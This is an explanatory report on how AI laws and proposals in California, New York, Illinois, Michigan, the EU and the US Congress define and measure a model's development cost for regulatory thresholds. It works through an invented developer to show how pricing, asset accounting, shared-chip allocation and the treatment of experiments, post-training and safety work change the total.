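# Measuring the development cost of an AI model for legal thresholds: definitions, capitalised assets and shared infrastructure

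## What a development-cost threshold is, and the accounting it relies on

A development-cost threshold is a legal test that applies requirements to an AI model, or to the company that makes it, once the cost of creating the model passes a set sum. The sum is usually $100 million in American bills. A developer above the threshold might have to write a safety plan, assess whether its model could help someone cause mass casualties, and report serious incidents to a state agency.

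*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert working group wrote at the request of the state's governor, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule. Whoever exceeds a fixed value on some measure gets more scrutiny. Such rules are common outside AI. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer supervision, and businesses with under $500,000 in yearly revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties under federal labour law. Banks and businesses can take these figures directly from their accounts, but an AI developer cannot get the cost of a single model that way.

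Most AI laws set their thresholds by computing instead of money. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo on the most advanced models, puts the European Union's threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps) and the Californian and New York thresholds at 10^26. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, added a $100 million cost test to its compute threshold, and a bill in the Illinois General Assembly offered the same cost test as an alternative to a compute threshold. New York's legislature also began with a test of compute spending, but a 2026 amendment replaced it with a test of $500 million in yearly revenue, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. California's current law has the same revenue test, and so does the Illinois act described in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the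 Bar on Frontier AI*. Cost has a smaller role in the EU's AI Act, where the estimated cost of training is one of several factors a regulator may consider.

### How developers make a model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. Training means running data through the model and adjusting the parameters until its outputs improve.

Development starts with data. Staff collect text, code and images, filter out what is useless or illegal, and buy licences for some of it. They also pay people to write more, which is expensive but needs almost no computing, and generate data with existing models, which takes a lot of computing but little labour. Meanwhile, researchers train small models to compare designs and mixtures of data before they commit to a large one. Many of these experiments lead nowhere, and some large training runs go wrong and have to start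 again.

The final training run comes next and produces the main weights (the finished parameters) of the released model. It can use tens of thousands of chips. Its compute is the number of chips multiplied by the time they run and the operations each performs per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single Nvidia A100, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second and performs about 1.9×10^20 operations in a week.

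After the final training run, the model can continue a text fluently but is not yet much of an assistant. Developers make it one through post-training. They train it further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, in which people or automatic checks score the model's answers and the scores determine how its parameters change. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning used around 1% of the main run's compute in most cases, and recommended leaving it out of the count. That percentage is now out of date because developers have since moved far more computing into reinforcement learning.

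The developer tests the model throughout the process, with a concentrated round of testing before release. If the results are bad, the developer may go back to post-training or to the data. After release, the developer uses chips to serve customers, often the same chips that trained the model.

Which of these stages count as "development" depends on the definition. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, include data curation, training, testing and scaffolding, which is the software around a model that helps it carry out tasks. They exclude human labour and hardware purchases, two of a developer's largest expenses. They knew of only two earlier public sets of guidelines for such accounting, one from an industry body and one a European Commission draft, which differ on what to count.

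### Why lawmakers wanted a figure in money

Legislators worried about dangerous models would ideally measure danger, but a development budget is available earlier. *The California Report* points out that test results exist only after a developer has built the model, and data on its effects only after people have started using it. Heim and Koessler note that large training runs are so expensive that companies have a strong incentive to estimate their compute in advance. The timing mattered for SB 1047 because some of its duties applied before training. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), a developer would have needed protection against theft of the model, a way to shut it down and a written safety protocol before training began.

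How early a developer can know the figure depends on which costs it includes. A developer can estimate the cost of a planned final run by multiplying chip-hours by a going rate (a chip-hour is one AI chip reserved or used for one hour). But it cannot know in advance how many experiments will fail or how much post-training the model will need. If a threshold covers the whole cost of development, a project might cross it halfway through, too late to meet any duty that should have been met before the project began.

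Lawmakers also wanted to spare small firms. SB 1047 originally had no cost test, and its author, Senator Scott Wiener, announced the $100 million figure at a town hall, saying "We're not looking to cover startups", according to Transformer's *Wiener*, a news report on the event. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $50 million in about two years and $25 million in about four, so a fixed compute threshold would cover smaller and smaller companies unless the law also set a minimum cost.

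A cost threshold also excludes cheap models that turn out to be dangerous. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that SB 1047 covered only models that met both its compute and cost thresholds, so the cost threshold could only reduce the number of models covered. The Assembly committee also recognised that if the cost of training runs of 10^26 operations fell below $100 million and such models proved capable of grave harm, the legislature itself would have to change the dollar threshold.

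Another reason New York's legislature first chose compute costs was that most AI developers did not yet have significant revenue, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). A company with billions from investors but nothing yet to sell would fall below a revenue threshold, though its spending could still put it above a cost threshold.

*The California Report* called monetary cost difficult to calibrate across developers and said training compute might still be the better measure, if only as a first filter. Two estimates from the 2024 debate illustrate the difficulty. Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, assuming an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, a price they called rather optimistic. Their estimate excluded staff and any other computing. *Legal Considerations* assumed that a run above 10^26 operations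 would cost more than $100 million. A model just over the compute threshold would therefore have been exempt under the first estimate and covered under the second.

### Expenses, assets and shared costs

Such differences come from ordinary accounting choices that a bakery also has to make. Suppose a baker who sells bread every day makes a wedding cake to order and wants to know what the cake cost.

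The sugar flowers are a direct cost. She bought them for this cake and can find the receipt. She expenses them, which means she charges them against the month in which she uses them. The oven cost $10,000 and she expects it to last five years, so she capitalises it, which means she records it as an asset and spreads the charge over those years. The yearly charge, called depreciation, is $2,000 if she spreads the price evenly and expects to get nothing for the old oven at the end.

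The baker uses the oven for both bread and cakes, so that $2,000 is a shared cost. Dividing it among its uses is called allocation, and the rule for dividing it is an allocation key. If she allocates by time, the cake's share is $4, because it took two of the 1,000 hours the oven ran that year. If she allocates by sales, its share is $10, because the cake brought in $400 of her $80,000 in sales, or 0.5%. Neither figure is wrong. Both would halve if she expected the oven to last ten years, and both ignore the hours when it was idle. If she had instead rented a neighbour's oven at $8 an hour, the cost would have been $16, and she would have an invoice for it.

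Accounting choices change the cost of a cake by only a few dollars. An AI developer makes the same choices about its chips, and the amounts involved can decide whether a law applies. Staff costs raise a milder version of the same problem. An engineer who works on one model all year is a direct cost of that model, while one who maintains software for all the company's models is a shared cost.

A developer's published accounts don't show what a single model cost to develop. Accountants prepare them each year for a company or group of companies, because investors and tax authorities want to know how the whole business has done. A threshold may apply to one model, over however long it took to make. If a project runs from September to the following June, its costs are split between two sets of accounts. Both combine them with the costs of other models under broad headings such as research and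 development, and show depreciation on the chips only for the whole business. Managers may also keep project budgets, but each company sets its own rules for them.

Revenue tests probably appeal partly because they are close to the way accountants already work. New York's current test, for example, uses the revenue of a company and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year. Its original cost test was harder to apply because it required spending of more than $100 million across a developer's models and more than $5 million on a single model, so a company-wide total was not enough.

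### An invented developer

To show the effect of each choice, the table uses an invented developer with round figures. The developer spends a year on one new model and serves customers from the same cluster of chips.

| Illustrative input | Figure |
|---|---|
| Chips owned | 20,000 |
| Purchase price, with servers and networking | $50,000 per chip, $1 billion in all |
| Chip-hours available in the year | 175.2 million |
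| – final training run | 48 million |
| – experiments, failed runs and post-training | 72 million |
| – serving customers | 35 million |
| – idle | 20.2 million |
| Power and site | $0.30 per chip-hour used |
| Market rent | $3.00 per chip-hour |
| Staff on the project | 300 staff-years |
| Pay per staff-year | $500,000 in cash and $500,000 in shares |
| Speed in use | 8×10^14 operations per second per chip |
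| Compute of the final run | about 1.4×10^26 FLOP |

The 175.2 million chip-hours are 20,000 chips multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year. The final run uses as many chip-hours as the whole cluster could supply in 100 days, and experiments, failed runs and post-training together use half as many as the final run. Idle chip-hours are those the developer has paid for but does not use. Market rent is what a cloud provider would have charged for the use of the same chips, and a staff-year is one person's full-time work for a year.

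The speed is the average the chips achieve in practice, which is lower than the maximum a manufacturer advertises. Multiplying 48 million chip-hours by 3,600 seconds per hour and by 8×10^14 operations per second gives the total in the last row. That total puts the model above the 10^26 threshold in the Californian and New York laws, with little room for dispute.

Its cost is harder to determine. The developer paid $1 billion for the chips, ten times a $100 million threshold, but it still owns them at the end of the year and has used them for other work. It also paid 300 people's salaries, half in its own shares, and some definitions of development exclude labour. Whether the model cost more than $100 million depends on how the chips and salaries are counted.

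## Reading the legal test: what is costed, at what price, and who decides

Legislators can settle some of these choices in the wording of a cost test. To produce a single figure, the wording has to fix five things. It has to define the unit as either one model or a company, with or without other companies under the same ownership. It has to identify the activities whose cost counts, such as the final training run alone or all of a company's AI research. It has to set the price basis, which could be what the developer paid, what its accounts show for the year, or what a cloud provider would have charged. It also needs a date for those prices and, if the test adds up spending, a period. Finally, it has to name the assessor who works out the figure. If the wording leaves any of the five open, the developer has to choose for itself and may not find out that it chose wrongly until a regulator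 or a court disagrees.

### Pricing the computing behind one model

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing for that training cost more than $100 million. AGORA's archived text, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required the developer to assess the cost "reasonably", using "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training".

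Under this rule, it makes no difference that the invented developer owns its chips rather than renting them. Its final run took 48 million chip-hours, which would cost $144 million at a market rent of $3.00 per chip-hour, so the bill would have covered its model. A rival that rented chips at a discount for an identical run starting on the same day would have arrived at the same figure. The $1 billion purchase, the useful life of the chips and the cost of electricity do not affect the result.

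The result still depends on the rental price. The model falls below the threshold at any price under about $2.08 per chip-hour. At the $1.80 that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, it would cost $86.4 million. The definition required an average price but did not specify which cloud providers to include, or distinguish hours bought on demand from those bought under a three-year contract.

It also left "training" undefined. Salaries and data licences clearly did not count, since they have no cloud price, but it was unclear whether experiments, failed runs and post-training did, since they use the same chips as the final run. If they counted, the invented developer would have to price 120 million chip-hours, for a total of $360 million. Its model would then stay above the threshold until the rental price fell to 83 cents per chip-hour.

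New York's legislature dealt with this problem when it passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The official text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defines compute cost as "the cost incurred to pay for compute used in the final training run". The person doing the training calculates it from average published prices for cloud computing in the United States when training starts. This definition excludes experiments and failed runs, so the invented developer's figure is $144 million. Outsiders can also look up published prices more easily than private contract terms. Zvi's *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a blog commentary that supported the bill, called the definition "as clear and generous as one could hope".

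"Cost incurred to pay" seems to mean money actually paid, but a developer that owns its chips receives no cloud bill. The instruction to use published prices probably means that such a developer should count what it would have paid to rent them. "Final training run" is harder to interpret because the Act did not define it. A developer could argue that the final run is its last round of reinforcement learning, which might cost far less than $100 million.

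Both definitions required a model to meet a cost test and a compute test, so a model that cost $99 million would not be covered even if it passed 10^26 operations. A commenter on Zvi's post noticed this and added that cheaper hardware might make it easier to avoid coverage. Under the Illinois bill, SB 3444, meeting either test is enough, so the invented developer's model would qualify whatever it cost.

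The Illinois General Assembly bill would shield developers of frontier models from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they meet conditions that include publishing a safety protocol. A developer just below both thresholds might therefore want its costs to look higher, whereas under SB 1047 or the RAISE Act it would have wanted them to look lower.

### Leaving the assessment to the developer

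SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act both had the developer assess its own costs. The word "reasonably" presumably lets a court reject a figure that no careful developer would have reached, but only if someone brings the figure to court. SB 1047's yearly audits and signed compliance statements applied only to developers of covered models, so a developer that put its cost at $99 million would have had to provide neither.

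Developers also had to start with a forecast of the cost, because some of the bill's duties applied before training. The bill fixed the price at the start of training, but developers still had to predict the number of chip-hours. If the hypothetical developer had planned a run of 32 million chip-hours, it would have expected a cost of $96 million and started without any duties under the bill. If the run had then grown to 48 million chip-hours, the model would have crossed the threshold partway through.

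An earlier version of SB 1047 needed a second cost figure, for penalties. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which analyses the bill as it stood in June 2024, gives the maximum penalty for a first violation as 10% of the covered model's development cost, not counting labour, and 30% for later violations. The committee's summary of the penalty gives no price basis or date for this cost, though the committee gives both for the threshold. If development meant only the final run at market rent, the invented developer's maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $14.4 million. If it also included experiments, failed runs and post-training, the maximum would have been $36 million, excluding any data the developer had bought.

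### Keeping the threshold up to date

Under SB 1047, the $100 million cost threshold would have risen each year with California's consumer price index from January 2026. The state's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute threshold from January 2027, with 10^26 staying in force until it did. The agency would have had no power to set the cost threshold, as the law firm Covington's blog, Inside Global Tech, explained when the bill passed.

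This left the agency able to exempt models by raising the compute threshold, but with little power to add them by lowering it. At the invented developer's speed and a rent of $3.00, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $104 million, so the two thresholds almost coincide. If other developers' costs were similar, lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would have brought in hardly any models, because nearly all those between the two figures would have cost less than $100 million.

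Consumer prices are also a poor guide to the price of computing. With inflation at 3% a year, the threshold would reach about $109 million after three years. If the rent had fallen to $2.00 by then, a developer could carry out almost 1.6×10^26 operations before reaching the threshold. Both the indexing and the lower rent would exempt larger models.

### Adding a developer's models together

The RAISE Act placed its duties on a "large developer", which meant a person who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million "in compute costs in aggregate in training frontier models". The aggregate requirement resembles a company-wide spending test, but it added very little to the test for a single model. An ordinary frontier model had to have a compute cost above $100 million, so the first one a developer trained also took it past the aggregate threshold. Models below that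 cost did not count, so a developer that trained ten models at $90 million each would have had an aggregate of zero after using $900 million of computing.

The aggregate threshold could affect whether a developer was covered only if all of its frontier models were distilled, because those models qualified at $5 million each. In an earlier New York State Senate version, the $5 million figure was part of the company test, so a developer needed one frontier model above $5 million as well as $100 million in total. In the version that passed, the $5 million figure applied only to distilled models.

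The Act set no period for the aggregate and made no adjustment for inflation. Because each run was priced at the rent when it started, a developer with several models would have added together prices from different years. The definition did not mention affiliates, but it counted a "group of persons acting in concert" as one person, which might have stopped a company from dividing its training among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold.

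Michigan's House Bill 4668, of June 2025, adds up the cost of models over a limited period. The House Fiscal Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act* (2025), an analysis for legislators, explains that a large developer must meet two conditions. The developer must have a foundation model whose computing power cost at least $5 million at "prevailing market prices", and, according to BillTrack50's summary of the same act, its total must exceed $100 million in the past 12 months. Unlike New York's aggregate, this total can fall as well as rise, so a developer that stopped training large models would leave the law's scope after a year. The bill is still pending. A committee approved it in September 2025, but LegiPlex's page on the act (2025) showed no movement after that month when it was stored in June 2026.

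New York has dropped its cost test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On March 27, 2026, she signed an amendment that takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the old article and introduces the $500 million revenue test. This test specifies the period it covers and how to treat affiliates, which the old aggregate cost test did not.

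Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the change narrows the group of large developers, but Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* had already noted that a revenue test and a compute-cost test could cover different companies.

The amended Act covers some smaller companies that the original did not. The original imposed duties only on large developers, while the amended Act requires every developer of a model above 10^26 operations to publish a transparency report and report serious incidents. Such a model with a compute cost of $99 million was outside the original Act, but its developer now has these basic duties regardless of revenue.

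### Counting what a company spends on research

A cost test can also measure a company's total research spending instead of the cost of each model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued for regulating large developers instead of particular models and drafted a sample clause. It covers any person or company that "has spent more than $1 billion" on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Covered research means work on broadly capable models with the express or foreseeable aim of matching or surpassing typical human reasoning or adaptability.

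They argue this partly because a model's training compute is hard to count. They asked, for example, whether the count should include the computing used to generate synthetic data, or the extra computing when a run fails and restarts from an earlier point. A company-wide total avoids many of these questions, because a failed run or an experiment that helped three models counts as research spending regardless of which model it was for.

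Ball and Ramakrishnan offered the clause only as an illustration, and it leaves several important points undefined. The most consequential is the meaning of "spent". Suppose it means cash paid, and the invented developer bought its chips in the same calendar year as its project. The total is almost $1.19 billion, made up of $1 billion for chips, $150 million for cash salaries and $36 million for power and site. If the developer repeats the project the next year without buying more chips, the total is $186 million. If "spent" instead means the charge in the accounts, with the cost of the chips spread over a useful life of five years, the total is $386 million in both years and the developer never reaches the threshold.

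The clause has no rule for chips that both train models and serve customers, or for staff paid partly in shares. It does not mention affiliates, although the paper recognises that closely related companies may produce a model together. It also does not specify who assesses the spending or what counts as a plan to spend, which could be a board-approved budget or a chief executive's forecast to investors. The paper suggests that legislators could count only spending on compute, or use compute spending and total research spending as alternative or joint conditions. A compute-only version would bring back some of the difficulties in deciding what counts as training.

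*The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, published in July 2025 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave two examples of similar triggers from the company's internal discussions: annual revenue of around $100 million, or research and development or capital expenditure of around $1 billion a year. Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings, so the second example could cover a company in the year it bought a large cluster, even if it used most of the cluster to serve customers. In a June 2026 framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering developers of models above 10^25 operations that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic did not mention capital expenditure in that spending trigger.

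The most detailed spending test is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that a bipartisan group introduced in July 2026. It applies to developers of models above 10^26 operations and adds duties in two steps, for large and very large developers. A large developer has had revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI-related development expenditures over the preceding 36 months. For a very large developer, the figures are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in expenditures. Affiliates count toward these figures, and a developer's status can change on the first day of each month.

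The bill defines these expenditures as amounts "paid or incurred" for AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation, "without regard to whether such amounts are expensed, capitalized, deducted, or amortized". This answers the main question about Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause, because a developer counts the full price of its chips when it buys them, however its accountants spread the charge. The whole amount drops out of the total 36 months later, even if the chips are still in use.

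The remaining difficulty is that an amount counts only if it is "attributable" to those activities, but the definition gives no method for dividing shared costs and does not mention share awards. The invented developer's chips were used for development for 120 million of their 155 million working hours and for serving customers the rest of the time. Dividing the purchase price by hours attributes $774 million to development. Cash salaries, power and site bring the total to $960 million, just under the first threshold. If the share awards also count, the total rises to $1.11 billion. If the full price of the chips counts, the total passes $1 billion even without the share awards.

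The bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and consider both inflation and changes in the cost of developing models. SB 1047's price index would not have reflected those changes in development cost.

The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, says this provision is aimed at laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. All three use revenue tests, so the bill could bring cost measurement back after the states had dropped it. In September 2026, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill as pending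 before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that month that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the term ends in January 2027.

### The texts side by side

The table compares the main texts on the five points. "Blank" means that the definition leaves the point open.

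| Text | Unit | Activities | Price basis | Date or period | Assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | One model | Training; meaning blank | Average cloud market prices | Start of training | Developer, reasonably |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025: model test | One model | Final training run | Average published US cloud prices | Start of training | Person doing the training, reasonably |
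| RAISE Act as passed in 2025: company test | Developer; affiliates blank | Final runs of frontier models only | Average published US cloud prices | Prices at the start of each run; period blank | Person doing the training, reasonably |
| RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | Company with affiliates | None; the test counts revenue | Gross revenue | Preceding calendar year | Blank |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan sample clause | Individual or entity; affiliates blank | Research and development on broadly capable AI | Blank | Prior calendar year, or plans for the current one | Blank |
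| Anthropic example of July 2025 | Company; affiliates blank | Research and development, or capital expenditure | Blank | One year | Blank |
| FRONTIER Act (introduced 2026) | Company with affiliates | Development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation | Amounts paid or incurred; allocation key blank | Preceding 36 months | Blank |

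## Deciding which activities count: the final run, experiments, failures and safety work

Most of these texts use only a word or two, such as "training" or "development", to describe the activities that count. A developer has to interpret those words, list the work its staff and chips did, and decide whether the cost of each item belongs to the model. For the invented developer, those decisions account for the whole difference between $144 million and $360 million at market rent.

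The original RAISE Act counted only the final run's compute. Casper, Bailey and Schreier take a broader approach, and their first principle is to count all spending on the technical work that went into producing the AI system. They are worried about loopholes, because a developer near a threshold has a reason to reclassify work as something exempt. Their third principle does exempt work done only to reduce risks to society.

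The choice between the approaches depends partly on why a legislature wants the figure. If cost is a stand-in for what a model can do, only spending that made the model more capable should count, which excludes a wasted training run. If cost is a stand-in for the developer's resources, the wasted run should count too, since only a rich company could have afforded it. Supporters of SB 1047 had both purposes in mind.

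### Data

A licence for a newspaper archive is easy to count because the developer has an invoice for it. It is also worth counting, because two developers can spend the same amount on chips and end up with very different models if one has better data. But the developer can reuse the archive. If it trains five models with it, charging the full price to the first overstates that model's cost and understates the cost of the other four. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives some of the most detailed public estimates of development cost, but it leaves out data purchases and lists this as a potentially significant omission.

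Existing models generate synthetic data, and most of the cost is for chip time. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how to measure training compute under the AI Act, count the compute used to generate synthetic data, including data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all 100 to find those ten.

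The Commission does not require developers to count publicly accessible synthetic data, since it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. This exemption is sensible for a count of operations but would work badly in a cost test, because a developer that had spent $20 million generating data could remove the whole sum from its total by publishing the data.

A compute test also favours developers who buy human writing over those who generate synthetic data, because paying expert writers $20 million adds almost nothing to a count of operations. A cost test can treat the two alike if it counts data purchases as well as computing.

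### Experiments and abandoned runs

The Commission leaves out computing that improves the model "only through lessons learnt by humans", and gives exploratory research as an example. One argument for this is that lessons are hard to assign to a single model. An experiment on how to mix data may improve every model the company makes for years, and there is no obvious way to decide how much of the experiment's computing to count towards the next one.

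Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that a competitor who learns from the leading companies what works could match their results for a fraction of the original cost. A test that counts experiments might therefore cover the company that ran them but exempt a competitor that used its findings to build an equally capable model.

On the other hand, the final run would probably have failed without the experiments, and they can be the largest part of the cost. Exempting them also gives developers a reason to label training as experimentation. Suppose the invented developer trained a model for 30 million chip-hours, called it a research prototype, and then started its "final run" from the prototype's weights with another 18 million. At $3.00 per chip-hour, the final run would cost $54 million instead of $144 million, and the released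 model would be the same. The Commission's guidelines prevent this because they count the computing behind any existing weights that a developer builds into a new model. The original RAISE Act left more room for it because it did not define "final training run".

Part of the work done in a failed run can survive in the released model. During a large run, engineers regularly save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. If training goes wrong, they return to the last good checkpoint, change something and continue, losing only the work done after that checkpoint.

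The 2024 *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI companies, recommends leaving out discarded versions and branches because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. If the invented developer had abandoned a run after 12 million chip-hours and started again from scratch, the Forum's approach would cut the developer's total by $36 million. This prevents two identical models from falling on opposite sides of a threshold because one developer had faulty networking. It also makes the total easier to forecast, since failed runs are unplanned.

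A failed run still uses chips, and the developer's engineers presumably learn something from it. Leaving failures out also requires better records than counting them. A cloud bill covers every hour of a run that restarted several times, so a developer that wants to subtract the lost work has to show how many hours passed between each failure and the last checkpoint before it.

### The final run and post-training

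The final run is the only activity that every cost test based on training includes, and the cluster's scheduling software should have a record of the run's chip-hours. Deciding how much of the work after the run to include is harder.

Post-training changes the model's weights and often adds a good deal of capability, so leaving it out is hard to justify. The AI Act's explanatory text lists pre-training (the long first stage of training), synthetic data and fine-tuning as methods that enhance a model before deployment. The amount of compute used in post-training varies widely. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimated OpenAI's spending in 2024 and assumed that the company's o-series reasoning models took between 1% and 30% of the compute of the models they were built on. The same percentages of the invented developer's final run come to between $1.4 million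 and $43 million.

Post-training that adds 10% to a model's operations can add considerably more than 10% to its cost. Chips usually perform fewer useful operations per second during reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of the time generating answers. Denain and Wu assumed a much lower rate for reinforcement learning than for pre-training.

The main objection to counting post-training is that it has no natural end. Developers keep improving a model after its release and often make several versions from one base model. Adding the cost of every update to a running total could push a cheap old model over the threshold years later. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that if several versions exceed a threshold, the developer should report only the best one in a fixed period, such as six months. A cost test could instead stop counting at release and treat a major update as a new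 model, but it would then need a rule for how to treat the cost of the base model. Denain and Wu count a shared base once when they add up a company's training runs. That works for a company total, but if the threshold applies to single models, each version's cost has to include the base.

### Evaluation and safety work

Suppose a developer has spent $98 million on a model and plans to spend $5 million testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. If the tests count, running them takes the developer over a $100 million threshold. The developer could stay under the threshold by skipping them, an incentive few legislators would want to create. Casper and colleagues address this problem by exempting work done only to reduce societal risk.

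The exemption fits the weapons tests well, because such tests have little commercial value. It fits less clearly with training the model to refuse dangerous requests, which protects the public but also protects the developer's reputation and makes the model easier to sell to cautious businesses. Training on human feedback is even harder to classify. It can make a model less likely to mislead or abuse people, but it also does much to turn the model into an assistant that customers will pay for. When the same examples in the same run do both, the chip-hours are a joint cost, and there is no single correct way to divide them between the two purposes.

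A strict reading of "only" limits the exemption to little more than the weapons tests, while a loose reading lets a developer relabel a large part of post-training as safety work. Suppose the invented developer used 5 million chip-hours on tests for dangerous capabilities and 15 million on training with human feedback. The strict reading takes $15 million off its $360 million total, and the loose reading takes off $60 million. This developer stays well above the $100 million threshold either way, but one with the same safety spending and a total of $140 million would fall below it under the loose reading.

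The European Commission classifies work by its effect on the model, not by the developer's purpose. Its guidelines exclude "purely diagnostic processes" that do not enhance capabilities, such as evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Effects are easier to check than purposes, since a test that does not change the weights looks different in the records from a training run. However, this approach also exempts purely commercial testing, such as comparing a model's coding ability with a rival's. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests still counts because it changes the weights.

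A cost test could exempt only separately recorded tests that both leave the weights unchanged and concern a named risk to the public. That would still remove the penalty for running the weapons tests. Safety training would count towards the cost, because exempting it would require a regulator to decide how much of a training run was for safety, and nobody has a reliable way of doing that.

### Two published lists compared

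The Forum's brief and the Commission's guidelines both give rules for counting operations, not money. They agree on several points, but the guidelines cover more activities.

| Activity | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Private synthetic data | Not addressed | Count, including discarded samples |
| Exploratory experiments | Exclude discarded versions and branches | Exclude if only people learned from them |
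| Abandoned runs | Exclude | Not listed; depends on whether they contributed to capabilities |
| Final run | Count | Count |
| Post-training | Count; report only the best version in a fixed period | Count |
| Separate models that score answers during training | Not addressed | Exclude |
| Evaluation and red-teaming | Not addressed | Exclude if purely diagnostic |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Exclude | Exclude |
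| Separately trained models combined into one | Count all, if the developer then trains them together | Count all |

Under the Commission's treatment of synthetic data, a developer that generates a million samples and keeps a thousand counts all million, but if the experiment fails and it keeps none, it counts none. The rule is consistent, because in the second case the model learned nothing from the data, but the chip time cost the same in both.

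*Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's research centre, recommended a similar approach. They would count all computing that directly contributes to updating a deployed model's parameters, then allow specific exclusions. Their starting point is narrower than Casper and colleagues', which includes technical work that never changes the parameters.

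The guidelines are not binding, but the European Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*. According to the guidelines, the list of exclusions may change as technology evolves, so a developer cannot assume that the current list will apply to its next model.

Legislators could not copy either list into a cost test unchanged. For example, a developer can save memory by having its chips discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. Both lists exclude these repeated calculations because they add nothing to the model, but they take up chip time that a cloud provider would charge for. To exclude them from the cost, a developer would have to estimate how much faster the run would have been without them, even though its chips might not have had enough memory to run that way.

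Numerical precision causes a similar mismatch. Both lists count every operation equally, however many digits the chip uses. But chips work faster at lower precision. For one Nvidia chip, Denain and Wu used a peak speed about 1.5 times as high at the lower of two common precision settings. If the chips were equally busy at both settings, the same number of operations would take about a third fewer chip-hours at the lower one and cost about a third less.

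### How much the boundary changes the total

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only around $500 million, or roughly 10%, paid for the final runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

The $5 billion is an estimate based on documents that investors saw in September 2024, which included forecasts for the last months of the year. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research computing, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and doubled the $1 billion to estimate what OpenAI had actually spent. Without that adjustment, the total would be $4 billion and the final runs' share would rise to about 12%. The cost of the final runs is also an estimate.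 For GPT-4.5, the researchers based it on a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days.

Company filings have since provided better totals. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed their shares in January 2026, and Denain and Wu compared those figures with estimates of what the companies' training runs cost. Final runs made up 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. The MiniMax share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training might have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models' training runs lowers the share to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind those models.

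Whether a $100 million threshold would cover MiniMax depends on which spending counts. Its final runs cost about $32 million altogether, so none of its models would come close to the threshold if only final runs counted. MiniMax would be covered if the threshold applied to research compute across the whole company.

These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations, because experiments tend to leave chips waiting between jobs. Anthropic's IPO filing gives a much larger total. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. This breakdown does not separate final runs from experiments.

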